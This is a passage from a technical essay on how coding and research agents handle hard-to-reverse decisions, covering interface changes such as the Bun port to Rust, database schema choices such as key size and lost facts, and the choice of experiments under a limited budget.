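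The programming language Python is an example of a widely used interface that did change. In December 2008 its developers released Python 3, which they deliberately made incompatible with Python 2. Some differences, such as a new way of writing the print command, were easy to fix, and the developers supplied a program that converted old code automatically. Text was harder to convert because Python 2 let programs mix it with raw bytes, the uninterpreted data in files and network messages, while Python 3 kept the two apart. The old code often did not record which values the programmer had meant as text, so a converter could not reliably work it out.

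A team also could not move to Python 3 until the libraries it used had moved, and library authors kept supporting Python 2 because many of their users still ran it. Python's developers first planned to end support for Python 2 in 2015, then postponed it to January 2020, more than 11 years after the release of Python 3.

Lookahead probably would not have prevented this. Python first appeared in 1991, the same year as the first version of Unicode, now the universal standard for encoding text. Python's designer could hardly have known how programmers would come to handle text. The plan for leaving Python 2 is a better example of a decision where foresight helps, because by 2008 Python's developers could see that thousands of libraries depended on one another.

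### Have agents made reversal cheap?

If agents can rewrite a system in days, early mistakes may no longer matter much. One example is the port of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and users download it over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, chose Zig in 2021. Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust catches many such mistakes before a program runs.

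In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says that until recently the choice of language was a one-way decision for a project like Bun. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it. They could not have fixed bugs or added features in the meantime. He says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the memory bugs one at a time. Under the cost formula, keeping Zig had a lower cost than reversing the choice.

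In May 2026 Sumner had up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude models translate the code at once, while he supervised. He spent about three hours with Claude agreeing on rules for turning Zig patterns into Rust, and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy translated each file and two others looked for mistakes. Building the first complete version produced about 16,000 errors. Eleven days after the start, the new version passed Bun's entire test suite on six platforms, and he merged it. At Anthropic's list prices, the work cost about $165,000.

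Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result. He says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the new version since June and that barely anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the version number of the Rust release, which was not yet generally available, in his own copy of Claude Code, so users did receive the new version.

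The port is strong evidence that agents can easily reverse a choice behind an interface, given a good test suite. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they worked unchanged on the new code, and they made over a million checks. Sumner also kept the same architecture and as much of the old behaviour as he could. Bun's users did not have to change anything, so the work required did not depend on how many of them there were.

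A redesign lacks both advantages. If the team had changed how programs ask Bun to read a file, every program that reads files through Bun would have needed work. The old tests would have failed, as expected, and somebody would have had to decide what the new ones should require. The online shop faces the same problem when it moves to pages. Agents can update its 40 internal callers quickly, but they cannot edit the accountants' programs or shorten the deprecation period.

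The port also introduced 19 known regressions, or things that worked before the change and failed after it. The tests missed all of them, though the team has since fixed them. In one, the new code crashed on a stray byte at the end of certain text that the old code had ignored, so the team restored the old behaviour. In another, a temporary value left in the code cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. Users relied on both of the old behaviours although no test required them, which fits Hyrum's law.

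Willison argues in *Writing code is cheap now* that agents have made programmers' habit of careful planning out of date, since it formed when a few hundred lines of clean, tested code took a day or more. When instinct says that something isn't worth building, he advises asking an agent to try it anyway, because the worst outcome is some wasted computing. But he adds that good code still takes much more work than code alone, partly because its design must leave room for later changes without adding complexity for changes that may never come. Staron (2026), in *Toward Design and Architecture-Level Intelligence*, likewise expects design and architecture to become more valuable as code becomes easier to produce.

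Faster coding does not always favour the greedy choice. If agents make all coding ten times faster, building the shop's helper and updating 40 callers both take a tenth of the time, so the helper is still the better option. If only the rework becomes faster, updating the callers takes 2 hours instead of 20, and the bare list becomes the better option, with an expected total of 1.6 hours against about 2 for the helper. This second case may often be realistic, because updating callers is repetitive work that tests can check, like the Bun port.

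When an interface has outside callers, faster coding strengthens the case for thinking ahead. Suppose coding takes a tenth of the time, but supporting the old version still takes 24 hours over the year. Returning pages from the start then adds only 12 minutes of work instead of 2 hours, and avoids more than 8 expected hours of later work instead of 18.

### Does agent-written code become harder to change?

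Reversal is also easy only if agents leave behind code they can still change, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reviews several studies. In one, Larsen and Moghaddam found no change in the number of architectural smells, which are signs of structural trouble such as circular dependencies, after Java projects adopted agents. Other work found that the structure of agents' code deteriorates faster than that of people's code over long series of changes, which the benchmark SlopCodeBench measures. Another study found that more capable models tended to write more bloated code with more connections between its parts, and that detailed instructions did not prevent this.

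Some of the growth in complexity comes from the requirements. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, Sagenschneider (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 make the same 60 changes to one function of a sample veterinary clinic application in each of two architectures. Each change came in a fresh session, so the agent knew the earlier ones only from the code. In the architecture built with the Spring framework, an agent adds a business rule by inserting a statement in existing code. In the one built with OfficeFloor, Sagenschneider's own framework, each rule becomes a small separate function.

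He measured complexity partly by counting the independent paths through the code. With no instructions about structure, the count rose from 404 to about 652 in the Spring version and from 351 to about 656 in the OfficeFloor version. The finished totals differed by 15% across both architectures and five kinds of instruction or review. Instructions strongly affected where the complexity ended up in the Spring version but barely affected it in the OfficeFloor version.

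Over 60 changes, the more concentrated code was cheaper and faster for agents to change than the separate functions, and slightly easier for a fresh reader to understand. This result goes against Sagenschneider's own interest, as he acknowledges, which makes it more credible. He tested only one model on one small part of one application, and the OfficeFloor agent had detailed style instructions that the Spring agent lacked. Still, an evaluator cannot assume that the tidier architecture is the far-sighted choice. It is far-sighted only if it makes later changes cheaper, and 60 changes may be too few for that.

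### Choices that agents make and nobody reviews

An agent makes architectural choices even when no one has asked it to. *Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) surveys six coding tools and identifies five ways this happens. A developer may switch to a model with different coding habits. An agent may divide the work among several helpers, and the system ends up divided the same way. It may fall back on habits from its training when the developer has set no rules, use a template that already fixes the database and login system, or connect to other services in whatever way the tool provides. The choices take seconds and come bundled together, usually with no record of the reasons.

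To illustrate this, Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three prompts. It wrote 141 lines of code when they asked for answers from a list of common questions, 472 when they asked for replies in a fixed format, and 827 when they gave the chatbot tools such as looking up an account. Much of the extra code was necessary because the prompts asked for different abilities. They don't present the exercise as proof, and it gives little evidence about whether any of the choices would be hard to reverse.

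*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) tested more directly what an agent builds without architectural guidance. Given only the required features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 built complete, working systems in which all request handlers used one shared data store. A judge gave these systems an average of 5.08 out of 10, against 8.42 when the prompt also described the intended architecture. The model processed almost the same amount of text in both cases. Each average covers only three runs, and the judge deducted the most for departures from an architecture the agent had never seen. A shared store may be the better choice for a system that stays small.

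Once an early choice is in the code, later agents tend to copy it. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 5,625 trials with four agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents added a function to a small task-management program, and six details could be done in two ways, such as returning an identifier as a number or as text. With no similar code to follow, all four agents preferred the same option for every detail and chose it in 359 of 360 runs. The preferred option was usually the most direct one, as a greedy choice would be. When all the existing code did the opposite, the agents followed the code in 359 of 360 runs.

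The prompt in those runs told the agents to follow existing conventions, so they copied partly because they were told to. But in four real open-source projects, with no guidance on the choice, agents handled errors the way neighbouring code did in all 945 working solutions that Zhu and colleagues could classify. Neighbouring code influenced the agents far more than code elsewhere in the project. When three files handling the same kind of data as the new code used the less popular option, 96% of solutions adopted it, compared with 4% when the three files handled a different kind of data.

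Copying an earlier choice makes a system more consistent, but it also adds places that must change if that choice was wrong. If the first agent returns identifiers as numbers, later agents may do the same in every function they write beside it, without considering alternatives. An evaluator therefore learns little about an agent's foresight from a task whose starting code already settles the important choices.

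Where code is placed can cause the same kind of trouble. *ContextCov* (2026) gives the example of an agent that adds a function to the code editor VS Code for tidying file paths. The agent might put the function beside the code that needs it, although the editor's rules require general tools to go in a shared bottom layer. The function works in either place at first, but other parts of the editor may later need it and be unable to use it without breaking the rules on which layers may depend on which.

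Developers who work with agents describe similar problems, though mostly as impressions. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), 13 respondents considered agents suitable for high-level planning and 23 did not, and one warned that agents' architectural decisions can "come to bite back". *Context Before Code* (2026), an account of building two systems largely by prompting, describes prototypes in which the rest of the program had to wait for slow AI computations, and concludes that developers cannot put off such infrastructure decisions. The systems' developers also had to check by hand that the generated code kept different customers' data apart.

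Human review of each change may not have caught these choices. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that reviewers mostly notice surface defects and style, and that teams protect their architecture better with design documents and records of past decisions. Zhu and colleagues' results support the use of written rules. When every existing function contradicted what they wanted, the agent succeeded in 59 of 60 runs with a written rule that took priority over the old code, in 38 of 60 with a code example, and in none without guidance. In the open-source projects, adding a rule to the standing instructions that the agent reads at the start raised success from 0 to 117 of 120 runs. Such a rule governs only new code. The functions that already return numbers, the outside programs that call them and any data those programs have saved stay as they were until somebody changes them.

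## Data schema decisions: what cannot be recovered later

A database schema sets which tables exist, which columns each table has, what kind of value each column holds, and how rows in one table refer to rows in another. The online shop might have a table of customers, with columns for name and email address, and a table of orders in which every row includes the customer's number. Like an interface, these tables get harder to change as more code depends on them. They also accumulate data, which later work can rearrange but cannot supplement with information that nobody saved.

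### A wrong structure and a missing fact

Suppose the shop keeps each customer's full name in one column and later needs surnames separately. A programmer can write a script to split the names, fix the odd cases by hand and update the code that reads them. That might take days, but the surnames are already in the data.

Now suppose the sign-up page has to check that customers are adults. The programmer makes the greedy choice and stores only each customer's age, which is all the check needs. Two years later the shop wants to send birthday vouchers. No script can work out a birthday from an age, and many customers will ignore an email asking for their birthday.

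The two cases differ in whether a person with unlimited time and access to everything the shop keeps, including backups, logs and old emails, could produce the missing value. If so, the structure is wrong and the shop can migrate the data at a finite cost. If not, the reversal cost R in the cost formula is infinite, so the shop has to do without the value, and the expected cost is the build cost plus p × L. Leaving a fact unrecorded is therefore the strictest kind of commitment, though not always an important one. Without birthdays the shop loses some voucher sales, but it may lose far more if it cannot show the tax office where it sent its parcels.

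Storing a fact from which others can be worked out, such as a date of birth instead of an age, often takes no extra work. Storing everything is a bad idea, because an organization has to protect any personal data it keeps and, in many countries, delete it on request.

### Where the trouble usually starts

A key is the value that identifies a row, and other tables store it to refer to that row. A number that means nothing outside the database is a safer key for customers than an email address, even though the shop already has the addresses and each belongs to one person at a time. If email addresses are the keys and a customer changes address, a programmer has to update every order that refers to the old one, which is tedious but possible. If an email provider gives an abandoned address to somebody else who then signs up, two people's orders end up under one key, and the shop may be unable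 to separate them.

Choices of number type also differ in whether they can be repaired later. Many programs store prices in a format that cannot represent 0.10 exactly, so long sums drift by fractions of a cent. A programmer can fix this by rounding each stored price to the nearest cent. But if the shop records parcel weights in whole kilograms and a carrier starts charging per 100 grams, nobody can recover the more precise weights of parcels that have already left.

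Times stored without a time zone can be ambiguous even within one city, because an hour repeats when the clocks go back. An order stamped 02:30 that night may have come before or after one stamped 02:40. Storing times in UTC preserves the sequence, but knowing whether a customer ordered in the morning or the evening, local time, also requires storing their location.

Overwriting data is the decision whose harm takes longest to appear. When a customer moves, the simplest code replaces the old address with the new one, and the old one may not matter until an auditor asks about a parcel from three years ago. Copying the address into each order preserves it. Teams often see the need for history late. *Toward a Web Information System Benchmark* (Curino, Moon and colleagues, 2008) lists a growing need to preserve past content as one of three main reasons why the database behind Wikipedia grew.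 A history table added later can hold earlier versions only if someone kept them elsewhere.

Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and exchanging structured messages, identifies each field by a number instead of a name, so programs can misread old messages if a deleted field's number is reused. Suppose the shop deletes field 4, a phone number, and later gives the number 4 to a delivery note. A program that opens an old message will then print the customer's phone number on a parcel, because the format gives it no way to detect the mix-up. Protocol Buffers' *Language Guide (editions)* describes an error on reading as the best case, and lists leaked personal data and corrupted data among the other possible results.

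Protocol Buffers' *Proto Best Practices* warns that a deleted field's number is not safe to reuse, even when no current code uses the field, because old messages may still be in a log. An agent that knows this rule can prevent the problem with one line that reserves the number. Assigning numbers takes a little more foresight. Numbers 1 to 15 take up one byte in each message and 16 to 2,047 take two, so the fields that will appear most often should get the low numbers.

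### When a 32-bit key runs out

Databases usually number new rows automatically. In many older systems the number is a 32-bit integer, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. Once the count reaches that value, the table accepts no more rows. A table that grows by a million rows a day reaches the limit in about 5.9 years, or about 2.7 years if the daily rate doubles every year. Deleting rows does not help, because the database normally does not reuse their numbers.

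A 64-bit key would last 25 billion years at a million rows a day. Choosing one means naming a different type when creating the table, and it uses four more bytes per row than a 32-bit key. Over 2.1 billion rows, that adds about 8.6 gigabytes, and as much again wherever another table or an index repeats the key.

In November 2018, the events table of the project management service Basecamp ran out of key numbers. The table recorded almost everything users did, so for nearly five hours they could read their data but not change it. Basecamp (2018) called the outage avoidable. The team was already working on larger keys but had misjudged how quickly the numbers were running out. Ruby on Rails, the programming framework that came out of Basecamp, had made 64-bit keys the default the year before.

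Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free security certificates for websites, had a similar outage a year later. *2019.11.17 Autoincrement maxed out* (Let's Encrypt, 2019) reports that about 820,000 requests failed and that nobody could get a certificate for five and a half hours. Converting the full table to 64-bit keys could have taken hours or days. A developer found that the code did not need the old rows in that table, so the team renamed it and created an empty one with 64-bit keys. The fix went live 55 minutes after they found the cause. The post-mortem describes the team as lucky that the table was only auxiliary.

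Before frameworks made 64-bit keys the default, a developer had to estimate a table's growth to see that a 32-bit key could run out. An agent using a current version of Rails now gets a 64-bit key automatically, so a 64-bit key in a new project isn't evidence that the agent planned ahead. Keeping 32-bit keys in an existing system can be reasonable. In a support thread, *Getting this error a lot in Sidekiq (Retries and Dead lists)*, a developer of the forum software Discourse says the team decided against changing every table because the risk far outweighed the benefit and very few forums would ever have 2.1 billion posts. A user replied that notifications, which pile up much faster than posts, seemed to have reached the limit on their forum. Because tables grow at different rates, the estimate has to be made separately for each one.

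### Changing a schema while the system runs

Suppose the shop starts letting customers split an order between two addresses. The orders table has one address column, so the team adds a deliveries table with a row for each parcel. The shop cannot shut down for a week to make the change, so the team makes it in steps.

| Step | How to undo it |
|---|---|
| 1. Create the new table | Delete it |
| 2. Write each new order to both places | Stop writing to the new table |
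| 3. Copy in the old orders (the backfill) | Delete the copies and run it again |
| 4. Read from the new table | Read from the old column, which is still up to date |
| 5. Stop writing to the old column | Copy recent orders back, if they fit |
| 6. Delete the old column | Restore a backup, which lacks everything written since |

The team has to start writing to both places before the backfill, or orders that arrive during the copying will be missing from the new table. Before step 4, the team can also read from both and compare the results.

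The steps are easy to undo as long as the old column can hold everything in the new table. Once the first customer splits an order, it no longer can, whatever step the team has reached, because one column can't hold two addresses. So the team should keep the new feature switched off until it trusts the new table.

Willison, in *Online migrations at scale*, summarises how the payments company Stripe used much the same sequence in 2017 to let customers have more than one subscription. Heaton (2015), in *Migrating bajillions of database records at Stripe*, explains that the team in an earlier Stripe migration made a long series of small changes because a single change to thousands of lines was bound to miss something. Small steps also let the team run the new code alongside the old and recover from mistakes.

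In *Backfills should fail in minutes, not days*, Keleher describes a simpler method, in which a team copies the data, stops all writes, and then moves reads and writes to the new system. This takes less code but leaves little chance to find mistakes before users do. He recommends reading from both systems and practising on a subset of the data.

The marketing software company Iterable had to roll back during a migration when its new data store slowed the service down. Engineers isolated the store, fixed the fault, turned writes back on and allowed two to three days for the backfill before they resumed checking. Iterable's *Running Large Backend Migrations Safely* reports that customers had about 30 minutes of slow service and that no data was lost.

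### How often schemas change, and why many never do

Curino and colleagues followed the database of MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, from April 2003 to November 2007. In that time it went through 171 versions and grew from 17 tables to 34 and from 100 columns to 242. They took 74 kinds of database query from a 2004 release and ran them against every later version. By the end, 77% failed, although the changes had affected only about a third of the old schema. One redesign, of how the software stored successive versions of articles, broke over 70% of the queries. Wikipedia kept running after the redesign, so even the structure of its central records could be changed, but most of the code that used them had to be rewritten.

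Qiu, Li and Su (2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Co-evolution of Schema and Code*, studied 1,464 schema revisions across ten open-source applications. Depending on the application, the mean number of lines of code changed with each revision was between 89 and 1,352, but the median was only 5 to 27. Most revisions therefore came with few code changes, and a few large ones raised the mean. The counts are rough, because developers also commit unrelated code with schema changes and sometimes update the affected code in a separate commit. In most of the applications, 60–90% of schema changes fell on a fifth of the tables, and nearly 40% of tables never changed.

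Later studies found even less change. *Gravitating to Rigidity* (Vassiliadis, Zarras and Skoulis, 2016) examined eight databases and found that most tables had few updates or none. In seven of the eight, developers never removed a table that had been there for most of the project's life. *Taxa and Super Taxa of Schema Evolution* (Vassiliadis and Kalampokis, 2022) covered 327 open-source projects and found that 132 (40%) had never changed their schema.

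A schema may never change because it was right from the start or because its developers were afraid to touch it. Vassiliadis and colleagues think fear is the likelier explanation, since changing a heavily used table means changing all the code around it, but they stress that their data cannot establish causes. Vassiliadis and Kalampokis cite interviews in which database administrators appeared to avoid schema changes on purpose. According to MIT DSAIL's *Database Design*, developers store the same data in several places to avoid changing the schema, and the data decays until someone has to rebuild the whole system. The DSAIL researchers have six years of data from a large Brazilian online retailer and describe their analysis as early.

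Some schemas also go unchanged because the project stops or never faces a new requirement. A list of countries, for example, rarely needs a new column. A reviewer cannot distinguish these explanations by counting schema changes, but can by looking at how developers handled new requirements. If the existing tables already had room, the design was good. If programmers put delivery instructions into the column for a customer's second phone number, the design was wrong and they chose to keep it. That can be the right choice when L is smaller than R, but a reviewer who counts only schema changes will miss that decision.

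### What cheaper coding saves

According to the timeline Basecamp published during its outage, the team took 31 minutes to find the cause, write the fix and test it. Converting the table took another 3 hours and 4 minutes, and checking the data took 86 minutes. If agents had done that first 31 minutes of work ten times faster, users would have waited about 28 minutes less out of 5 hours. At Let's Encrypt, engineers spent four hours looking for the cause, so a faster diagnosis could have saved much more time.

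Easier coding helps most with the code around a schema, such as the queries that MediaWiki's developers had to rewrite. It also makes the double writing in a live migration easier, which should reduce the fear of changing a schema. It does not help the shop with old messages in other companies' logs, which it cannot edit, or with birthdays it never asked for. Thinking ahead about a schema is therefore useful mainly for deciding what to record, and less so for deciding how to arrange it.

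Most of the evidence on agents is about how they arrange data. *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?* (2026) had language models design schemas from the written requirements for 757 databases. The models recovered the tables more reliably than the column types and the links between tables, which requirements often leave unstated. *On the Limitations of Large Language Models for Conceptual Database Modeling* (2026) found that no combination of model and prompt met its standard for data integrity, and recommends that people check the results.

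*Can LLMs Normalize Databases?* (2026) tested how well language models normalise databases, which means splitting tables so that each fact appears only once. A bad split can make it impossible to reassemble the original rows, so a team that then deleted the old tables would lose information permanently. With a plain prompt, the fairly small model Qwen3-30B scored 0.95 out of 1 for including the right columns but only 0.48 for splits that kept the original recoverable. Giving it examples and having it check its own work raised the second score to 0.63.

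*A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026) reports that a baseline system moving databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL converted about 85% of tables and none of the queries. Systems may also score well on such work with little reasoning. In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026), a program that copied the most similar training example beat every system built on a language model.

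These studies judge a schema or migration soon after the model produces it, mostly against a reference answer or checklist. If the requirements mention only a check that customers are adults, a schema that stores ages instead of birth dates can match the reference exactly and lose no points for it.

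## How to choose experiments when the budget is scarce

An agent can delete the code of a failed experiment, but it can't recover the compute, money or laboratory time the experiment used. Spending from an experiment budget is therefore a commitment, even when it doesn't lock in any code, interface or data format. The agent keeps what it learned but gives up the best other use of those resources, and it may notice this only near the end, when it has a better idea and too little budget left to test it.

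### What a wasted experiment costs

If the budget covers more experiments than the agent wants to run, wasting one doesn't hurt its results. An evaluator should therefore check that the agent would run more experiments if it had the budget. If so, an agent with 24 runs that wastes one has to drop another from its plan. It will drop the one it expects least from, so the loss is usually small. The loss is large when the agent can no longer get the minimum number of good results, or run the combination of experiments, that the goal requires.

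*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) contains six research campaigns built from published laboratory studies. An agent orders measurements in batches and sees the results of each batch before ordering the next. In one campaign, it has three batches of ten to find at least 21 selective variants of a biosensor, a biological detector for a chemical. An agent that finds seven in the first batch needs 14 among the other 20, while an agent that finds three needs 18, or 90%.

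Only 7 of the 30 trials passed. In those, an average of 70% of the first batch were hits. The failed trials reached that rate only in the last batch, which was too late. The agent orders the first batch before the campaign has returned any results, so the good starts came from the data supplied at the outset and from what the agent already knew. Passing also required a model that could rank unseen variants.

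### A procedure for spending the budget

The following steps work for a person or an agent:

1. State the final decision, and what a good or bad choice would be worth.
2. List the experiments that could inform it. Note what each one costs and which others must come first.
3. For each possible result, write down the choice it would lead to. If every result of an experiment leads to the same choice, that experiment cannot help with this decision.
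4. Run the experiment, or the group of experiments, that improves the decision most for its cost.
5. Update the estimates and repeat. Stop when no remaining experiment is worth what it costs.
6. Keep a reserve for failed runs and for repeating a surprising result before acting on it.

Agents often keep no budget in reserve because a reserve produces nothing when everything goes well. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an agent chose measurements on a real laboratory instrument. Four of the 20 measurements in its campaign were repeats, and 2 of the 28 samples never gave usable data.

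Computer experiments fail too. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that develop models for industrial recommender systems. One training run collapsed completely, and the same code then ran normally twice. Repeated runs of identical code typically differed by 0.001 to 0.002 in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks items and is 0.5 for a random ranking.

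In one business setting, the best of 47 experiments beat the existing model by 0.0018. If none of the changes had any effect, chance alone would still make the best one appear to win by about 0.0024 on average. An agent that spends its whole budget on new ideas therefore can't tell whether its best result is a real improvement. Yang and colleagues decide which models to try on live users by how large the gain is relative to this chance variation.

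### The one-step rule

Steps 3 and 4 need a way to value an experiment. In 2008 Peter Frazier, Warren Powell and Savas Dayanik proposed the knowledge gradient, which *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) describes as maximising what the next sample adds to knowledge. In symbols, the value of testing option x is

v(x) = E[max μ′] − max μ

where μ stands for the current estimates of how good each option is, μ′ for the estimates after the test, and E for the average over the test's possible results. The rule asks how much better the final choice would be, on average, if the agent ran this one test and then had to decide.

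Suppose a team can do only one final training run and must choose among four recipes. It has 12 hours of computer time for tests beforehand, and a test shows exactly how accurate a recipe will be.

| Recipe | Expected accuracy | Test time | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, known | 6 hours | 0 |
| B | 60 or 78, equally likely | 6 hours | 4 points |
| C | 64 or 68, equally likely | 2 hours | 0 |
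| D | 65 or 71, equally likely | 1 hour | 0.5 points |

Recipe A looks best, but the team would learn nothing from testing it. Recipe C is uncertain, but even a good result would not beat A. Testing B has a 50% chance of changing the decision, which would gain 8 points, so its expected gain is 4 points. B also has the highest expected gain per hour, at about 0.67 points compared with 0.5 for D.

If B scores 78, D can no longer beat it, and the team has exactly enough time left to repeat the test of B. If B scores 60, the team should spend an hour on D. This plan gives an expected accuracy of 74.25 instead of 70.

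The knowledge gradient is greedy because it considers only the next test, but it counts the information from that test as part of the test's value. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) notes that it is optimal by definition when one measurement remains, and that it finds the best of a fixed set of options as the budget grows without limit. Most real budgets lie between those extremes, where the rule can miss a good plan. How far it falls short depends on whether experiments add to each other's value.

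### When one step ahead is enough

Golovin and Krause (2010) proved in *Adaptive Submodularity* that greedy selection is close to the best possible plan if experiments have a form of diminishing returns called adaptive submodularity. This means the expected benefit of an experiment never rises as the results of other experiments come in. Their example is placing sensors that may turn out to be broken, where each additional sensor is expected to help less as the working ones cover more area. Tests that rule out possible diagnoses also meet the condition if the aim is to eliminate diagnoses with as much total probability as possible.

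If the condition holds, and an extra experiment never reduces the expected benefit, the greedy plan achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected benefit of the best plan with the same number of experiments. If the best plan uses ten experiments, running those ten would close the gap between the agent's current position and the best plan's result. With diminishing returns, at least one of them must close at least a tenth of that gap on its own. The greedy plan picks an experiment at least that good at each step, so after ten steps at most 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%, of the original gap remains. For larger budgets, this limit approaches 1/e, or about 37%.

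The guarantee describes the worst case, and greedy plans often do better. It also assumes that the agent knows the correct probabilities of the possible results, which a research agent rarely does. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, Golovin and Krause show that without diminishing returns, any efficient method can fall short of the best plan by a factor that grows almost as fast as the number of available experiments.

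To check the condition for a task, one can ask whether running one experiment would make another more valuable. This is common when measurements are noisy. If one training run is too noisy to change a decision, its value is close to zero, but averaging sixteen runs of the same recipe cuts the random variation to a quarter of a single run's, which may be enough to decide.

### Two tests that are worth nothing apart

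Suppose an agent wants to analyse blood test results from two hospitals. Each hospital is equally likely to have used an old or a new measuring method, and the files do not record which. The agent should pool the results if both hospitals used the same method and analyse them separately if they did not. The right choice saves ten days of later work and the wrong one saves none. The agent can learn which method a hospital used by re-measuring a stored sample, which takes one day per hospital.

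Without testing, the agent has an even chance of being right and expects to save 5 days. Testing one hospital doesn't improve its chances, because the other hospital is still equally likely to have used either method. Testing both makes the right choice certain, which raises the expected saving to 10 days. Since this takes 2 days, the best plan is to test both, for a net saving of 8 days.

Under the one-step rule, each test is worth zero, so an agent that follows the rule runs neither and expects 5 days. The lookahead gain is 3 days. Returns don't diminish here because the second test is worth nothing at the start but 5 days once the agent has run the first.

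The failure depends on the odds being nearly even. Suppose each hospital had a 0.7 chance of having used the new method, and each test took a day. The first test would raise the expected value from 5.8 days to 7. That gain of 1.2 days is more than the day the test takes, so an agent following the rule would run it. With one-day tests, the agent runs a first test only when the likelier method has a probability between about 0.64 and 0.86. It can avoid the failure by also estimating the value of pairs of experiments. With 16 candidates there are 120 pairs, few enough to check quickly.

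Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing experiments by replaying the history of their own research. Each policy picked from past experiments and received the recorded result of each pick. Some experiments combined two earlier ones, and a policy could pick a combination only after picking all of its source experiments. In the largest replay, which had 348 experiments, no policy picked any of the 83 combinations in 15 runs of 20 picks each. In the nine runs where an agent did the picking, it never picked all the source experiments for any combination.

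In a smaller replay with 21 experiments, the best recorded result came from combining two experiments. Every run found it, but the runs took between 7 and 20 picks when three would have been enough. Both of the combined experiments had beaten the existing model on their own, so even a short-sighted policy had a reason to pick them, which it doesn't have with the hospital tests.

Agents should not always aim for combinations. In the business setting of the larger replay, only 6 of 139 combinations scored higher than the better of their source experiments. An agent that valued each source experiment partly for the combinations it makes possible would have to account for this low success rate. Yang and colleagues suggest testing such a policy but have not yet done so.

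### How well agents choose

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model can predict which experiments are worth running. They used 2,653 completed experiments on training and running AI models, which had taken 171,862 hours on high-end graphics processors. Claude Opus 5 read descriptions of 16 proposed changes and predicted the gain from each, and the method picked the three with the highest predicted gains. The method's regret is how far the best of those three fell short of the best of the 16.

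The model's average regret was 58.2% lower with records of earlier experiments from the same research setting than without records. With records only from other settings, it was 52.2% lower. These percentages don't include the model's advantage over random picking. In the comparison across settings, the model had 77% less regret than random picking even without records, and 89% less with them.

The records took a lot of computing to produce. In one setting the model received only 34 past experiments, but experiments there averaged about 400 processor-hours each. Simple statistical methods with the same records also beat the model at picking experiments in one of the five settings, the one about the speed of running a model. The finding about borrowed records is therefore more useful for a team with a small budget, although Wang and colleagues tested them only on pretraining, the first and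 longest stage of training a language model.

Records of past results helped the model choose experiments far more than extra reasoning did. In one setting, the correlation between its ranking of proposals and the true ranking was 0.61 at low reasoning effort, 0.65 at maximum effort, and 0.89 at low effort with records. In a longer test with eight rounds and 24 picks in total, records from the same setting raised the final best gain by 15.8%, and records from other settings raised it by 11.6%.

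Every experiment in this study started from the same reference model, so picking one never made another possible. In that situation, an agent needs almost nothing except accurate forecasts, so the study is strong evidence about forecasting but weak evidence about lookahead.

Yang and colleagues' replays did include such dependencies, and more elaborate ways of choosing experiments still brought no consistent benefit. The simplest policy that used an agent rotated through the types of experiment in a fixed order, and the agent chose a candidate within each type. A second policy adapted the mix of types to past results, and a third let the agent choose both type and candidate. No policy performed best in every setting, and the fixed rotation stayed competitive.

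Random picking matched or beat the fixed rotation in all four settings compared, and it needed no calls to a language model. The 36 agent runs took about 430 minutes and 97.5 million tokens. But the replays contain only experiments that people and agents had thought worth running, and 560 of 636 completed model changes in the production records had beaten the existing model. Random picking succeeds much more easily on a well-chosen list like this than it would on everything an agent might try.

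Liu and colleagues tested an agent with different measurement budgets. They first measured 28 reactions for making a dye, covering six chemical oxidants at four doses each, plus four controls. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 then chose measurements from the saved data, with a limit between 1 and 28. No campaign found the best reaction with a limit of one or two measurements. Two of three did with a limit of four, and every campaign did with eight or more. The agent typically reached the best reaction at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

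All 23 campaigns used one plate of reactions, with at most three campaigns at each limit, and Liu and colleagues did not compare the agent with greedy or statistical selection. The best reaction used one oxidant at its highest dose. A fixed plan that began with the highest dose of each oxidant would have found it within six measurements, though we can only tell in hindsight that this plan was the right one. In a single campaign with a limit of 28, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best reaction only on its 21st measurement, but using measurements freely is sensible when the limit is not a constraint.

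Wen and Liu's hardest campaign gives better evidence that early patience can improve results. The task is to find magnetic alloys in two separate regions of possible compositions, and published work points to only one of them. Nine of 30 trials never reached the other region. The five that passed found most of their good alloys in the last two of four rounds, whereas successful trials in the other campaigns usually did well early. The five may have explored first and exploited later, as a far-sighted planner would, but they are too few to establish the pattern.

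### Choosing settings for a run fifty times larger

METR's RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, includes one called the Scaling Law Experiment. The agent must choose settings for a training run of 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, but it can only test runs below 10^16. The final run is thus at least fifty times larger than anything the agent has seen. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small runs, that predicts results at larger sizes. A common form for language models is

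loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where loss measures prediction error, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), D is the number of tokens in its training text, and the other letters are constants to fit. A run takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so for a fixed amount of compute a larger model has to train on less text.

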